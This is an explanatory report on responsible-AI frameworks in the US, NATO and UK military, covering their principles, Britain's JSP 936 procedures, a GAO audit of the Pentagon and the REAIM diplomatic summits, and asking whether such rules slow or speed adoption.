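# US Allies' Responsible Military AI Frameworks and the Debate over Speed

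## The first shared principles, 2020 to 2022

In military usage, responsible AI means designing, testing and using artificial intelligence under stated principles such as lawfulness, accountability and reliability. The US Department of Defense adopted a list of such principles in February 2020, followed by NATO in October 2021 and the United Kingdom in June 2022. The lists are very similar, and officials from all three expected the principles to speed up the adoption of military AI and make it safer.

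People in Washington now dispute whether such requirements slow adoption too much. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, favors speed. Its AI strategy of January 2026 lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, but does not estimate how much delay they cause. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, reply that many barriers deserved to go, but that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it fields. They argue that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, notes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Pentagon originally set up Responsible AI to speed adoption.

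The allies can be compared with the United States because they face similar threats, often buy the same software, and have published their rules. They also want to move quickly. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology*, a page last updated in November 2026, allied leaders endorsed a plan in 2025 to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months. The comparison is rough because most allies have smaller budgets and technology industries than the United States, which may be why a programme is slow.

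### Three layers of interoperability

Interoperability is the ability of allied forces to operate together. In *Interoperability* (2023), NATO asks only that equipment can connect and exchange data, not that it be identical, and counts doctrine, terminology and training as part of the same problem. For AI, it helps to separate three layers of interoperability: equipment, procedures and rules.

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *What Is Interoperability* (2025) uses the example of a Norwegian radar, a German air-defence unit and a Dutch command post in one operation. At the equipment level, the radar must send data in a format that the Dutch software can read. This is difficult even within one military. Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) notes that the US military keeps its drone video on several networks and in different formats. At the procedural level, the Dutch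 staff and the German crew must agree on who confirms that an aircraft is hostile, and in what order they relay the confirmation, before anyone fires.

The rules set the conditions under which each state lets an AI-enabled system act, including how much human approval it requires. These conditions are the state's national threshold. Suppose the Dutch software labels the aircraft hostile, and German rules require a person to check that label against the radar picture. The battery must wait for the check even if the data link is perfect and the procedure well rehearsed. Thresholds can differ for political reasons. Lin-Greenberg suggests that the German or South Korean government might oppose an ally's use of AI-enabled lethal weapons on its territory, and cites a survey in which 72 percent of Germans and 74 percent of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent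 of Americans.

Responsible-AI principles belong mainly to this layer of rules. They also reach into procedures, because they call for testing.

### The three lists

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, spent 15 months drafting the American principles, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). The principles cover both combat and non-combat uses. NATO based its own principles on its members' approaches and borrowed several American phrases almost unchanged. The British Ministry of Defence and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months. CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) lists harmony with allies' approaches as one aim of the work.

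| Subject | United States, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | United Kingdom, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with law | no separate principle | lawfulness | no separate principle |
| Effects on people | no separate principle | no separate principle | human-centricity |
| Human responsibility | responsible | responsibility and accountability | responsibility |
| Understanding the system | traceable | explainability and traceability | understanding |
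| Bias | equitable | bias mitigation | bias and harm mitigation |
| Testing | reliable | reliability | reliability |
| Stopping a system that misbehaves | governable | governability | no separate principle |

The gap on lawfulness matters least. NATO commits its members to national and international law, including humanitarian law and, "as applicable", human rights law. The British policy makes the same commitment in its body text rather than in its list of principles. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, finds that the United States accepts it too. The commitment adds no new duty for a commander who already obeys the law.

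Under the American responsibility principle, personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain answerable for what the system does. NATO kept the phrase and added that clear human responsibility must apply. The British version, in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), is more demanding. A team must define who owns each risk from development to decommissioning, even when the system's parts come from several suppliers. The duty holder, the person formally answerable for the system, should not accept it unless satisfied that they have enough control over it.

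The principles on understanding mostly place duties on developers. The Pentagon calls for auditable methods, data sources and design documents. NATO calls for review and validation at NATO level, national level or both. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts an audit of either the system or its outputs, which is sensible because nobody can fully explain some machine-learning models. Unlike the other two, it also extends the duty of understanding beyond its own staff to suppliers, civilians and allied forces.

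All three lists require steps against unintended bias, and NATO's explicitly mentions data sets. The British also include other harms, such as loss of privacy or military accidents caused by unpredictable behaviour, and expect developers to set performance thresholds and meet them throughout a system's life.

The reliability principles come closest to instructions for a test engineer. The American and NATO principles require a system to have explicit, well-defined uses, and its developers must test it within those uses for as long as it is in service. Good results on satellite images of airfields therefore do not officially count as evidence that a system works on images of city streets. The British want performance within acceptable limits and regular re-testing, especially when a system learns or moves to a new setting. These requirements suited the AI of the time, when most military systems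 did one job. Kane and Chaudhry note that generative models do many tasks and change constantly, which makes it hard to write well-defined uses for them.

The governability principle requires developers to build in the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The British list has no governability principle and covers human control under responsibility. But Britain has also signed up to NATO's list, so its developers face the requirement anyway.

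Human-centricity is a British requirement that the Americans and NATO lack. Developers must assess a system's effects on everyone it touches, including the targets of an attack, and Liivoja judges that this goes well beyond existing law. An American system entering British service could therefore need an assessment that its makers had no reason to carry out.

These differences are small compared with what all three lists leave undefined. The lists rely heavily on the word "appropriate", and none sets a national threshold. The UK Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but that can mean live supervision or only limits that a person sets beforehand. It gives the example of a hypersonic missile attack on a ship, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a human could react. An ally that required human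 approval for every shot would also satisfy NATO's principles, but it could be hard for its ships and British ones to share a defensive system.

### What NATO's review board can require

NATO describes its principles as a baseline and leaves existing national commitments unchanged. To make the principles usable, it created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022, with one nominee from each member country (NATO, 2022). Nominees may come from government, universities, companies or civil society.

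The board's main task was to produce toolkits and a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO planned a process standard, which would examine how a team developed and checked a system rather than set a score the system must reach. The arrangement has some force inside NATO's own bodies. Project owners there must periodically assess their own adherence to the six principles, and NATO expected its bodies to comply with the certification standard once the board issued it. Self-assessment is a modest check, since the people doing it want the project to go ahead.

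None of this binds member states. They may adopt the toolkits, and the board shares what it learns with them, but only "on a voluntary basis". The board therefore cannot make France test a French system in a particular way, or make Poland accept the result. Its founding terms already reflected the worry about delay behind the speed debate, requiring that its output not raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI.

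### British principles in the service of speed

The British documents of June 2022 go further and present responsibility as a means of going faster. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), one of four objectives is to adopt AI "at pace and scale", and the ministry calls its safe and responsible approach the best way to ensure fast adoption. It reasons that this approach builds confidence. Teams that know the legal, safety and ethical questions early can settle them before they delay a project, and companies, academics and allies are more willing to work with a ministry they trust. In the companion policy, the ministry warns that losing this trust slows innovation.

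The policy compares AI to electricity. Planners of a large military system begin with what it should achieve, not with whether electricity is safe, because engineers deal with safety during design, manufacture and use. The ministry wanted its staff to approach AI the same way and to explore ambitious ideas without filtering them out at the concept stage. But it ruled out weapons that attack without meaningful human involvement, and conceded that some concepts might prove impossible to deliver responsibly.

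The two aims conflicted over testing. In the strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence admitted that AI is hard to test and assure, partly because engineers often cannot explain a system's decisions, and called this a significant risk to its plans. It still wanted to deliver some algorithms within hours. It said it would reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, the rule it already applied to safety-critical equipment, and develop new test methods, including simulations.

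None of this is evidence that the approach saves time. In 2022 the ministry had consulted widely and tried its principles on hypothetical cases. CDEI acknowledged that principles would not be enough unless the whole organisation implemented them. The ministry turned its principles into required procedures only in November 2024, with a directive called JSP 936.

### Save time, cost time, or neither

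One claim about shared norms is that they save time, because an ally that trusts another's tests can accept the results instead of repeating the work, a practice known as mutual recognition. CSET's *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a 2021 study from a Georgetown University research centre, supports the general idea, arguing that aligned policies can improve interoperability in doctrine, procedures, legal frameworks and technical measures, while ethical gaps could endanger a coalition. *NATO Leadership on Ethical AI Is Key to Future Interoperability*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, similarly warns that without common principles nations might field AI systems that hinder joint operations. Both papers were forecasts, written before NATO had adopted its list of principles.

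The opposing claim is that norms take time because someone has to check compliance with each one. According to GAO, the Pentagon's 2022 plan for putting its five principles into practice had 64 lines of effort. That number suggests how much administrative work was involved, but it doesn't measure the delay to any particular system.

Sceptics of both positions can say that the norms are too general to slow adoption or speed it up. Liivoja describes the principles as legally non-binding guidance, and a state can endorse "appropriate" judgment without changing any of its procedures. The three claims can be compatible. A rule might add a month of review in one state but save a month for each ally that accepts the result, so the net effect on speed would depend on how many allies accept it.

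Suppose, for illustration, that NATO's 32 members share 10 AI systems. If every ally assesses every system itself, the alliance carries out 320 assessments (32 × 10). With full mutual recognition, one ally assesses each system and the rest accept the result, so only 10 assessments are needed. If the alliance splits into two groups that do not accept each other's results, each system is assessed once in each group, for a total of 20.

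In general, the total is the number of groups multiplied by the number of systems, regardless of the groups' size. If one ally rejects everyone else's results and nobody accepts its results, the total doubles from 10 to 20, as it would with an even split.

The figure of 320 is an upper bound for one version of each system. Not every ally uses every system, and Lin-Greenberg describes an alliance of AI "haves" and "have-nots" in which many members lack the resources for such technology. Some would probably rely on a larger ally's judgment without a formal agreement. The figure also measures labour rather than delay, since 32 countries can test at the same time, whereas under full recognition all of them wait for one assessor. The figure of 10 is too low for weapons, because the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges each state that has joined it to determine whether a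 new weapon is lawful. Another state's test report can inform that decision but cannot replace it.

Agreement on principles does not by itself reduce the total. NATO's reliability principle allows testing through "NATO and/or national certification procedures", so each of the 32 allies can follow it with a different procedure. To accept an American finding that a system is reliable, a German assessor would need to know which use the Americans tested, what error rate they tolerated and what data they used. Allies are often reluctant to share the data. Lin-Greenberg explains that states prefer to share finished intelligence reports because raw data can reveal the capabilities and shortcomings of the sensors that collected it.

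## Turning principles into procedures, 2022 to 2026

An assessor can answer questions about uses, error rates and data only if somebody has turned the principles into procedures. Between 2022 and 2026 NATO set goals for doing this, the British Ministry of Defence issued compulsory internal rules, and the Pentagon worked through a long plan that it has not finished. None of them has published figures on how long the procedures take, so this has to be inferred from the work they require and from officials' complaints.

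### NATO's revised strategy

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, mainly because of generative AI, which produces text, computer code and images. NATO kept the six principles of 2021 and called it vital to use such technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible".

The revised strategy has nine intended outcomes, up from six in 2021. One is a growing range of standards, assessment templates and review processes for responsible AI. Another is an alliance-wide system of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which would use test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. NATO also wants "growing interoperability between all AI systems throughout the Alliance", and measurable steps to bring AI into members' forces through its regular defence planning.

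Shared templates and test centres could save time. A small ally without a laboratory could send its software to a centre elsewhere, and a German assessor reading a Dutch report would know where to find the error rate. But none of the nine outcomes commits an ally to accept another's results. NATO planned only a baseline recommendation of best practices for testing and certification.

It is hard to say how much NATO has delivered, partly because outcomes such as a "growing range" of standards have no defined end point. The certification standard that NATO assigned to its review board in 2022 was still in development in November 2024, according to the British ministry. NATO (2026) released another technology strategy in November 2026, but it covers communication networks such as 5G and satellite links, and the 2024 document appears to remain the current one on AI. In the same month, ICDS's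 *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian research centre, described military AI adoption across European members as uneven. Interoperability between all AI systems therefore looks distant, though the principles may have little to do with that.

### Buying Maven in six months

NATO can buy AI quickly. Its communications agency, NCIA, and the American company Palantir completed the purchase of Maven Smart System NATO on 25 March 2025, according to the agency's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The software supports planning, intelligence and battlefield coordination at Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. DefenseScoop's *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system* quotes NATO as saying that it took only six months to go from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system. NATO must therefore have outlined the requirement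 around September 2024, soon after it revised its strategy. Resilience Media's *NATO Deploys Palantir's AI Warfighting Platform Amid Renewed Push for Interoperability* reports that NATO expected to deploy the system within 30 days of the announcement in April.

In RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), the analyst Noah Sylvia calls the speed of the six-month purchase "insane by defence standards", because armed forces usually take years to buy, certify and deploy software, which is often out of date by the time it is in use.

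NATO's own bodies are supposed to follow the six principles, so the purchase shows that having principles does not rule out a fast contract. It doesn't show that the principles helped, and the six-month figure doesn't show how long NATO spent assessing Maven against them or whether it did so before signing.

NATO also bought a mature product. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017, and the US military was already using its own version when NATO signed, according to AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025). Much of the development had happened before NATO wrote its requirement. If NATO also relied on American testing, Maven would be an example of the saving expected from mutual recognition, but the timetable alone cannot establish that it did.

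Five months after the contract was signed, the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), a NATO training headquarters in Norway, was still teaching selected staff to operate Maven so that it could use the software in its exercises.

### A vehicle detector under JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, turns the five British principles into instructions for project teams. The ministry gives object-detection software for surveillance as an example of AI that the directive covers, and predictive text on a commercial phone as an example of AI that it doesn't. A hypothetical tool that marks vehicles in drone footage, so that analysts need not watch every hour of it, would therefore be covered.

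**Ethical risk assessment.** The team must seek legal advice and assess the ethical risks at the outset. It identifies everyone the tool could affect, including the analysts, the people in the vehicles and civilians nearby, and considers both benefits and harms. It then rates the risk by impact and likelihood on a five-level scale from minor to critical. The rating reflects the risk that remains when the safeguards work as intended, so it should be lower if an analyst checks every marked vehicle before anyone acts on it. But an analyst with hundreds of detections to check may stop looking closely, and the team would then have rated the risk too low.

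**Evidence.** The team must define the conditions in which the tool is meant to work, such as daylight, a certain altitude and open farmland. It sets performance targets for those conditions and must consider the targets that applied to the people whose work the tool takes over. It needs three separate sets of footage. Developers train the model on the first and check their progress on the second, and a separate team uses the third to verify the result. The footage should come from cameras like the drone's own, and the model may need extra examples of rare vehicles to learn to recognise them. The team must also record where the data came from, analyse the hazards that the AI introduces, and tell users about the model's known errors and weaknesses. It does not have to explain each detection, because the ministry relies on testing instead.

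**Sign-off.** The level of approval depends on the rating:

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | the organisation that runs the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |
| Major | a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or exceptionally a minister |

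A detector that only helps analysts sort footage might be rated moderate risk and need only local approval. If the ministry connected the same software to a weapon, it would fall under "AI in kinetic effects", which receives special attention, and the decision could go as high as a minister. Responsible-AI policy clearly adds a step when a project has to go to a senior committee because of its ethical risk, even though its budget is too small to require it.

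**Use and annual statement.** When the detector moves from developers to an operational unit, the receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer must understand and accept the risk. The unit must stop using the detector if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. A material change, such as moving it from farmland to cities, can require a new assessment. Once a year, the board of each defence organisation sends the Second Permanent Under-Secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that an auditor could check. The statement covers the whole organisation, so the unit does not have to wait for it before using the detector.

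An American detector would still have to go through the process, and the senior officer would have to be satisfied that it met British policy. American test results could help, but an ally's approval has no automatic effect under JSP 936.

The slowest step is probably gathering independent footage, which may require new flights, but a buyer with no ethics policy would also want that footage to check whether the tool can find vehicles. The policy itself adds only the ethical assessment, the senior officer's involvement, the annual statement and any referral to a higher level. The ministry tried to limit the extra work by telling organisations to adapt existing processes instead of duplicating them. It also allowed teams to depart from requirements they could not meet if they assessed and managed the added risk. Many of the supporting tools did not exist yet, and the ministry called the directive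 in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state".

### The British review of October 2025

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) covers the first year and summarises statements from the ministry's Responsible AI Senior Officers. Seventeen organisations had appointed one, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the UK Hydrographic Office. The ministry describes its implementation as "at a formative stage", and a few of the organisations were not yet using AI.

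The main problem in every statement was a shortage of qualified and experienced staff. Some technical experts were supporting the senior officers on top of their normal jobs, which worked for individual projects but would be hard to sustain as the number of projects grew. Organisations also reported infrastructure limits, unclear development pathways, inconsistent contract terms and suppliers of varying quality. The ministry warns that these problems can duplicate work and frustrate suppliers.

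The Army was the most direct about the burden of the rules. It accepted the need for careful planning but said that "governance should not be overly bureaucratic", without saying that JSP 936 already was.

The ministry still maintains, as it did in 2022, that the rules speed up adoption. According to the review, teams now proceed with more confidence, and companies find it easier to work with the ministry because they know what it requires. The claim about speed is plausible for requirements like separate verification data, which a supplier can plan for at the start but may need months to add just before delivery.

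But the review is a self-assessment by the people responsible for making the system work. It does not report how many projects went through the process, how many were stopped or how long approval took, and it does not compare the process with the period before JSP 936. It shows what the senior officers found difficult, but it cannot confirm that the rules saved time. The House of Commons has published a separate report on AI capacity and expertise in British defence, and the review refers readers to the government's reply for details of training plans. The more detailed outside scrutiny comes from the United States.

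### What American auditors found

GAO published its study of responsible AI in the Pentagon on 14 October 2026. Officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, but they thought the real number was probably higher. Department records showed that 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were incomplete in April 2026, almost four years later.

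The central office was understaffed. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. That is one person for every 126 reported uses. Officials did not expect to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised.

Coordination also broke down when the council where different parts of the Pentagon discuss responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that, as a result, the Joint Staff struggled to coordinate its part of the plan, and the Air Force had difficulty learning what others were doing while it built its own oversight structure. The council has since resumed meeting,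 but it still had no charter when GAO reported. GAO recommended writing one and addressing the staff shortage, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department, including the military services, about one AI project each, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports. Four respondents said that no requirement for their project matched the department's responsible-AI tenets, the six priorities it had set in 2021. Four said that their offices had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. Nine of the ten, however, had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so. The sample is too small to represent the whole department, but it included weapons as well as office software. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for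 "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) likewise reports that officials admitted to following the guidelines loosely on some projects.

These findings weaken the claim that responsible-AI requirements were a major brake on the Pentagon. A requirement cannot have delayed a project much if the team did not apply it. The central division had only three employees, but it mainly supplied guidance while the services carried out the work, so projects did not all have to wait for its approval. The January 2026 strategy, which directed the department to move faster, cannot explain the gaps because the survey ran from June to August 2025. The study does not rule out delays in particular projects, especially those whose teams followed the guidance closely.

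### Separating the causes of delay

Much of what British and American officials complain about would remain even if their governments abolished responsible-AI review, which suggests that it has other causes.

Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) covers an earlier GAO study of AI procurement across the US government. Officials reported difficulty finding experts to judge companies' proposals, writing requirements, working out prices and fitting purchases into acquisition timetables. GAO found that the Pentagon was one of four agencies whose policies did not require them to collect lessons from such purchases, so a team may lose time to a contract problem another team has already solved.

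Hiring would also remain a problem. The Pentagon told GAO in August 2024 that it planned to label its AI job roles by September 2026 and needed more money to finish identifying its AI workforce. A year later it had provided no further information. Until the Pentagon knows which of its employees work on AI, it will find it hard to move them to waiting projects.

Data and infrastructure problems hamper both the projects and their reviewers. In GAO's survey, the Air Force said companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. The Marine Corps said responsible-AI tools were not available on its classified systems. Reviewers there have to work without the tools or find another method, and the resulting delay is due to both the requirement and the lack of tools on the network.

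Security accreditation, the approval that software needs before it can run on a military network, is the least documented of these causes. Its effect depends on whether responsible-AI review runs alongside it or after it. For example, if accreditation takes 12 weeks and the review takes six, running them at the same time takes 12 weeks in total, so abolishing the review would save nothing. Abolishing it would save six weeks if the review could start only after accreditation ended.

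Staff shortages also make it harder to tell how much delay the review process itself causes. A project may wait three months for the only qualified tester, who then needs a week. Its manager could reasonably say that the review took three months, but hiring a second tester would remove most of that delay. Both the British review and the GAO study found such shortages, so complaints about slow review probably include some delay that more staff would remove. Testing is also difficult to classify, because the same test can show both that a system works and that it meets an ethical principle.

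A lack of clear rules can also cause delay. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) found that the department's central AI office was overdue in producing an AI policy and a plan to carry out its adoption strategy. Other parts of the department did not know exactly what the office was responsible for, and the missing policy caused confusion between the office and the Pentagon's chief information officer.

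## The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits, 2023 to 2026

While defence ministries wrote internal rules, diplomats sought support for similar principles among states outside NATO. In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, where the US State Department published its own Political Declaration. The REAIM texts and the Declaration were voluntary, and the United States was a leading supporter of both efforts until 2025.

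### Ten measures that states "should" take

The first version of the declaration had twelve sets of practices, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a law journal article. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten measures, which largely repeat the American and NATO principles. Five of them come closest to describing actual work:

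- States should take steps "such as legal reviews" to ensure that they use military AI in line with their obligations under international law.
- Senior officials should oversee AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons.
- As under the American reliability principle, states should test a system within its defined uses throughout its life. If the system keeps learning, they should also check that its critical safety features still work.
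- People who use a system, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.
- States should be able to switch off a system that misbehaves, as under the American governability principle.

The other measures cover adopting the principles, reducing bias, exercising care, keeping auditable documentation and defining each system's uses. The text doesn't specify which applications are "high-consequence" or how much testing is enough.

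The declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, so it is not legally binding. It has no deadlines, inspections or penalties. Endorsing states promise that they "will" implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about their progress, but each government decides what is appropriate.

The United States wanted it that way. Bonnie Jenkins, then a senior State Department official, told the Hague summit that Washington approached military AI from the perspective of "responsible speed". Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons thought the declaration asked far too little. One from Stop Killer Robots, quoted in the law journal article, called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

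The declaration had 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023 and 47 later that month. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) lists the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and every EU member among the signatories. Counting the United States, the signatories include at least 27 of NATO's 32 members.

The endorsing states held a plenary meeting in 2024 and set up working groups. The process stopped after the change of US administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The United States does not appear to have formally withdrawn. The declaration has no procedure for leaving, and a government that loses interest can stop taking part.

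### From The Hague to Seoul

States lead REAIM, but companies, academics and civil society also take part. At The Hague, 57 governments, including the United States and China, agreed on a Call to Action that was general enough for rivals to support. They promised to continue the discussion and invited states to develop national frameworks for responsible military AI. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse the text, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

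The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action with 20 actions. More than 60 countries endorsed it, but China did not. According to Just Security, China objected mainly to language on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Blueprint gave little guidance on how to carry out its actions, and the organisers of the third summit wanted to provide more.

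| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | more than 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | no | no |

### What the Pathways to Action recommends

The Pathways to Action, which REAIM (2026) adopted in A Coruña, Spain, has 21 numbered recommendations, though press reports counted 20 principles. The document "invites" states and others to follow the recommendations, which is even softer than the "should" of the Political Declaration.

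Five recommendations are general. States should comply with international law, plan for responsible use from the start of a project, and hold people and governments accountable instead of blaming machines. They should improve methods for checking AI and recognize that capabilities may advance faster than those methods. Software that advises commanders should support human judgment, and the degree of human involvement should be "appropriate" to the task, the setting and the operator's fatigue.

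Another nine recommendations cover what each country should do domestically. Military personnel should help develop and test the systems, and operators should train on them before using them in the field. Governments should assess risks before deployment, review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, protect data from tampering, and keep audit trails. They should also write accountability into operating procedures, set clear chains of command, and name an official to coordinate responsible AI.

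The recommendation on testing is the most relevant to the speed debate. It encourages states to include testing requirements in their procurement and to certify systems "where appropriate", with requirements proportionate to the benefits and risks. They should also link each system to the specific uses they have tested it for. A team could therefore test a tool for sorting maintenance records less than one for selecting targets, but the text doesn't specify how much testing either needs.

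Under the international recommendations, states should develop a shared understanding of what military AI does, build confidence by voluntarily exchanging information, and help developing countries acquire expertise. The last four recommendations are about working with industry and researchers, including on safer interfaces between people and machines.

A commission set up by the Dutch government made five core recommendations in September 2025. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, finds only two of them in the Pathways. The summit left out three stronger ideas: a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

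### Who endorsed it

At the summit, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the Pathways. The number had risen to 40 by late February, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists 45.

The list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members, among them Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Türkiye. The eight missing are the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Poland, Slovakia and the three Baltic states are EU members and so had endorsed the American declaration, which has much in common with the Pathways.

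Observers have offered general explanations for the low number. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) cites attendees and delegates who said that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS adds that the summit lost momentum because it took place later than planned. These explanations could all be right, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline was due to the American position.

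The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were caught in a "prisoner's dilemma". In this problem from game theory, two rivals would both be better off if both held back, but each has a reason to press ahead whatever the other does, either to gain an advantage or to avoid falling behind. Brekelmans said that the speed of Russian and Chinese development made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use.

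The dilemma applies only where restraint reduces a state's military advantage, as it may when a state gives up a useful weapon that a rival keeps. A state that discovers in testing that its vehicle detector fails in snow benefits even if its rivals do no testing. Many of the A Coruña recommendations would likewise help a state whatever its rivals do, although testing that takes too long can still put it at a disadvantage.

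### American objections and the replies

The United States had explained its opposition to UN work on military AI three months before the summit. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea introduced the first UN resolution on the subject, and the United States voted for it. On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a follow-up resolution by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against it, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The full Assembly adopted it in December by 167 votes to 5.

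The American delegation called the resolution a step on an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards "a global governance regime". It feared "centralized control" over a critical technology and American "warfighters". It also argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. These objections were consistent with the July 2025 AI plan, in which the administration complained, as Grantland and colleagues note, that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulations.

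According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the Dutch delegate had presented the resolution before the vote as much more modest, describing a gradual approach that respected each country's pace and had no fixed endpoint. The main new element was three days of informal talks in Geneva. Russia opposed the resolution for a different reason, saying it promoted an exclusively Western idea of responsible use.

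The American objection makes more sense as a worry about what might follow the three-day meeting, which could not itself control anyone's armed forces. Many states want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and the Dutch had left the endpoint open. The objection is also to UN governance, so it doesn't fully explain why the United States declined to endorse the Pathways, which explicitly leaves sensitive decisions to national governments.

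REAIM's supporters responded by continuing the process. At A Coruña, the Spanish defence minister, Margarita Robles, argued for a framework focused on "ethical values", as Revista Española de Defensa's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026) reports. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, urge middle powers to continue without worrying too much about whether the United States and China take part. They point out that middle powers started REAIM, and suggest that it take over some of the Political Declaration's work helping states build expertise. Just Security is less optimistic about spreading norms this way, because so much of the world's AI comes from the United States.

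### The Geneva talks and a possible fourth summit

The talks the resolution called for took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The United States did not attend, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information, but reached no consensus. Russia rejected any binding measure. Most participants agreed only that more consultations would be useful. South Korea proposed that states spend the following months preparing ideas for the General Assembly's autumn session.

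Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a similar result. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers weakened the final agreement, which left open whether future measures would be binding.

The United States still supports some international efforts. Along with Russia, China, Britain and France, it helped to fund a new UNIDIR centre on AI, peace and security, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). In October 2026 the institute announced that the centre would open a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. Its director was vague about what the forum would do.

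It is unclear whether REAIM will hold a fourth summit. The Pathways refers to "upcoming REAIM hosts", but the A Coruña meeting ended without an announcement of a successor. RSIS argues that any future summit should focus on putting safeguards into practice, since REAIM has already produced three outcome documents.

### What an endorsement changes

Neither the Political Declaration nor any of the REAIM documents sets a test standard or an approval procedure. Like NATO's principles, they leave such details to each state, so any delay to a project would come from the procedures a state adopts to implement these texts. A state that already follows NATO's principles should need few new procedures.

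The texts' lack of detail also limits their use for mutual recognition. Under the Political Declaration, a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit its documentation, but allies have no right to see it. The Pathways encourages states to share their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments where national security allows. It doesn't ask them to share test results, such as how often a detector misses a vehicle, or to accept each other's approvals.

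Some of the recommendations could still save time if states followed them. If the Dutch recorded the uses for which they had tested the detector, the German assessor could quickly see whether Germany needed more tests. A named official in the Dutch ministry would make it easier to ask for the missing data. A country without its own policy could also start from the agreed text, which may be the most immediate benefit for states outside NATO.

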